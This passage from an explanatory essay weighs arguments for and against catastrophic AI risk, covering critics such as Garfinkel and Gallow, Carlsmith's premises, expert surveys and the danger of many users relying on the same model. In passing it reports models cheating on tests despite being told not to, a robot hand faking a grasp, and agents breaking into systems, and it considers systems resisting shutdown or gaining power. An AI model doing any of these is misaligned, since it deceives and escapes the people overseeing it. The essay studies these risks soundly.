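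Other critics think a capable system would understand what people meant. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a version of this point in an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Engineers already train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, and Garfinkel saw no clear reason why human preferences should be different. Language models have since made the point about understanding more convincing, because they can often describe what a customer or manager would want.

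Defenders of the argument answer that understanding an aim is different from pursuing it, and there is good evidence for this. In AISI's tests, some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. In METR's tests, adding "Please do not cheat" left the cheating rate at 80%.

However, Garfinkel's examples involve behaviour as well as understanding. A system that has learned to fly a helicopter both knows what good flying is and does it, because its training rewarded it for flying well. Training can also teach a system to act on human preferences, as long as people can recognise when it has done so. Training fails when they can't, as with the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera and appeared to be grasping an object.

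Garfinkel also criticised arguments that count possible designs. The classic argument often treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would be safe for people. Garfinkel replied that most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, yet nobody would predict that aeroplanes will fly with open windows. The outcome depends on how designers choose. This is a good reply for flaws that designers can spot in advance, such as an open window, but they may miss a flaw in an objective if it does no harm until a system is capable enough to exploit it.

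### Whether people would notice in time

Garfinkel expected that if AI improved gradually and spread through the economy, small failures in weaker systems would warn people before stronger systems could cause large ones. This has partly come true, since researchers have recorded thousands of loopholes and several break-ins, most of which caused no serious harm. Garfinkel accepted that warnings may not be enough, as with climate change, but thought people were still much better off with them.

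A warning helps only if its lesson still applies to later systems. Tests of Pan and colleagues' small networks did not show that larger ones would leave the car on the slip road. Developers also have to fix more than the failure they saw. The Go researchers stopped the original attack on KataGo, but newly trained adversaries found other attacks that worked.

Carlsmith's main reason for pessimism is that an AI system might work against the people trying to correct it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to outwit the people cleaning it up. A system that makes plans and understands its situation might see that it can't achieve its goal if someone switches it off, and act to prevent that.

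AI Frontiers describes work from 2024 by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found gaps in the argument that having a goal leads an agent to use harmful means. Gallow accepted that instrumental convergence contains "grains of truth" but thought it far from showing that catastrophe is the default outcome. For example, an agent booking a flight would fail if its user switched it off, but fighting the user would also be a poor way to book the flight, and the agent may have learned to value the user's wishes as well as the booking.

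The legal scholar Peter Salib, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay, raised a similar doubt about whether AI systems would improve themselves. A system can't be sure that a more powerful successor would share its goals, so it may have good reason not to build one. This is only partly reassuring, because human developers build more powerful successors anyway.

The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 looked more like recklessness than resistance. That is some evidence about those models, but it can't settle how systems that understand their situation better would behave.

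### Whether the systems would have enough power

The fourth premise of Carlsmith's argument is that AI systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Before it reached that point, governments could shut down data centres, banks could freeze accounts, and companies could withdraw the systems. A program that makes better plans than any person still needs money, equipment and cooperation, and existing institutions control most of these.

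Carlsmith accepts part of this objection. People transformed the planet in groups, using inherited technology and culture, and a single uneducated person would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But AI systems could also form groups and use technology. Carlsmith's second premise is that companies and governments will have strong incentives to use such systems. Institutions are better at stopping a system from seizing power than at stopping their own members from giving it power. For example, a bank will find it hard to keep using a committee to approve loans if its competitors let AI approve them in seconds.

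*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) reported no consensus on how likely AI systems are to escape human control with no clear way to regain it. It described the systems of the time as incapable of this, but noted growing evidence of the relevant abilities. Its assessment of those systems is from June 2025, before agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and may be out of date. Still, breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than AI holding power that no government could take back.

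An essay in AI Frontiers describes another possible danger, which would exist even if AI systems were very like people, including in how they optimise. People compete for scarce resources and sometimes fight over them, and people and AI systems might do the same. The essay proposes giving sufficiently capable systems the right to make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits, so that they would have more to gain from cooperating.

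### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included Russell's argument. Of the 1,322 researchers who answered, 54% called the problem it describes very important or among the most important in the field, and 14% thought it unimportant or not a real problem. Most (57%) thought it harder than other problems in AI. About as many thought working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems (31%) as thought it less valuable (30%).

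Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Of the roughly 650 who answered, 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would "find unexpected ways to achieve goals", and 69.1% thought the same about frequently behaving in ways that surprise people. Researchers considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

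The 82.3% figure is weak evidence about danger, because the question was only whether some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. AlphaGo arguably did this in 2016 with Move 37, and both a brilliant discovery and a harmful loophole would count. The answers suggest that researchers found the argument's premise about unusual options much easier to accept than its premise about power.

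The survey also included a direct question about catastrophe. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the answers with those from other surveys in a longer account, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which the audience at a Harvard event answered a similar question.

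| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, without a time limit, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
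| AI experts in the same study, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same as the first question | 40–60% |

The first and third rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Different researchers answered each question, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably affected the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether the question gave examples of other unlikely events.

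The estimates also depend on who answers. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave much lower figures than the AI researchers. The Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event about the danger, gave much higher ones.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that the 2023 result arose because worried researchers were more willing to answer, even though only 15% of those contacted took part. The invitation did not mention risk, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the FAQ still listed those results as forthcoming.

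These surveys are good evidence that concern about catastrophe extends well beyond a few campaigners, but poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Researchers whose forecast for mathematical proofs was off by about 19 years have no proven ability to forecast something that has never happened. AI Impacts itself recommends treating the figures as rough estimates.

### Many systems making the same choice

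AI could also cause great harm without any one system seeking or gaining much power. Suppose 100 cities each have an engineer who decides how to treat the water, and each engineer has a 1% chance per year of making a particular mistake that contaminates it. On average, one city a year has contaminated water, and its neighbours can help. If the engineers' mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more cities have contaminated water in the same year is less than one in ten million.

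Now suppose all 100 cities follow the same AI model, which also has a 1% chance per year of making the mistake. An average of one city a year still fails, but all 100 fail together about once a century. Each city's safety record would look as good as before.

Real engineers are not fully independent, because they read the same textbooks and copy each other. Cities could also adjust a model to local conditions or use different models. But Wang, Insulla and Montanari found that language models gave less varied answers than people on puzzles with several solutions, and that different models tended to favour the same solutions. Buying models from several companies may therefore protect cities less than it seems to. Danielsson and Uthemann have a similar worry about banks all selling at once.

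### Choices that people cannot check

The water engineers might catch the model's mistake if they could follow its reasons. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 912 researchers whether, in 2028, users of typical leading AI systems could know the true reasons for a system's choices. Of these, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely, and 20% thought it more likely than not.

People who can't check a system's reasons can still compare its answers with their own, but this becomes less useful as the system improves. Suppose an expert is wrong 6% of the time and a system 2%, as in the answer-key example. In 1,000 decisions, an expert who overruled the system at every disagreement would correct about 19 of its mistakes but introduce about 59 new ones, so the expert would do better to defer every time.

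But the 19 mistakes then go uncorrected, and counting them treats them as equally serious. If one of them would poison a city, overruling the system might be justified even if it caused 59 small errors. The expert can't tell in advance which disagreement is the serious one. After years of deferring, experts may also lose the skill to recognise it.

People don't always defer. Judges in New York rejected about half of the release assessment's recommendations for release without conditions in nonviolent felony cases. People are more likely to defer when a system has a long record of success and disagreeing with it takes time or puts their careers at risk. In the study of the health algorithm, doctors could overrule its suggestions but corrected only a small part of its bias.

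Organisations that can't check an AI system's reasoning can reduce the danger by checking its results. A hospital that follows an AI system's advice can compare its patients' recoveries with those at other hospitals, and stop following the advice if its patients do worse. This works for decisions that are made often and whose effects appear quickly. A government that follows AI advice on how to respond to a nuclear threat has few past cases to compare, and may not be able to reverse its decision if the advice is wrong.
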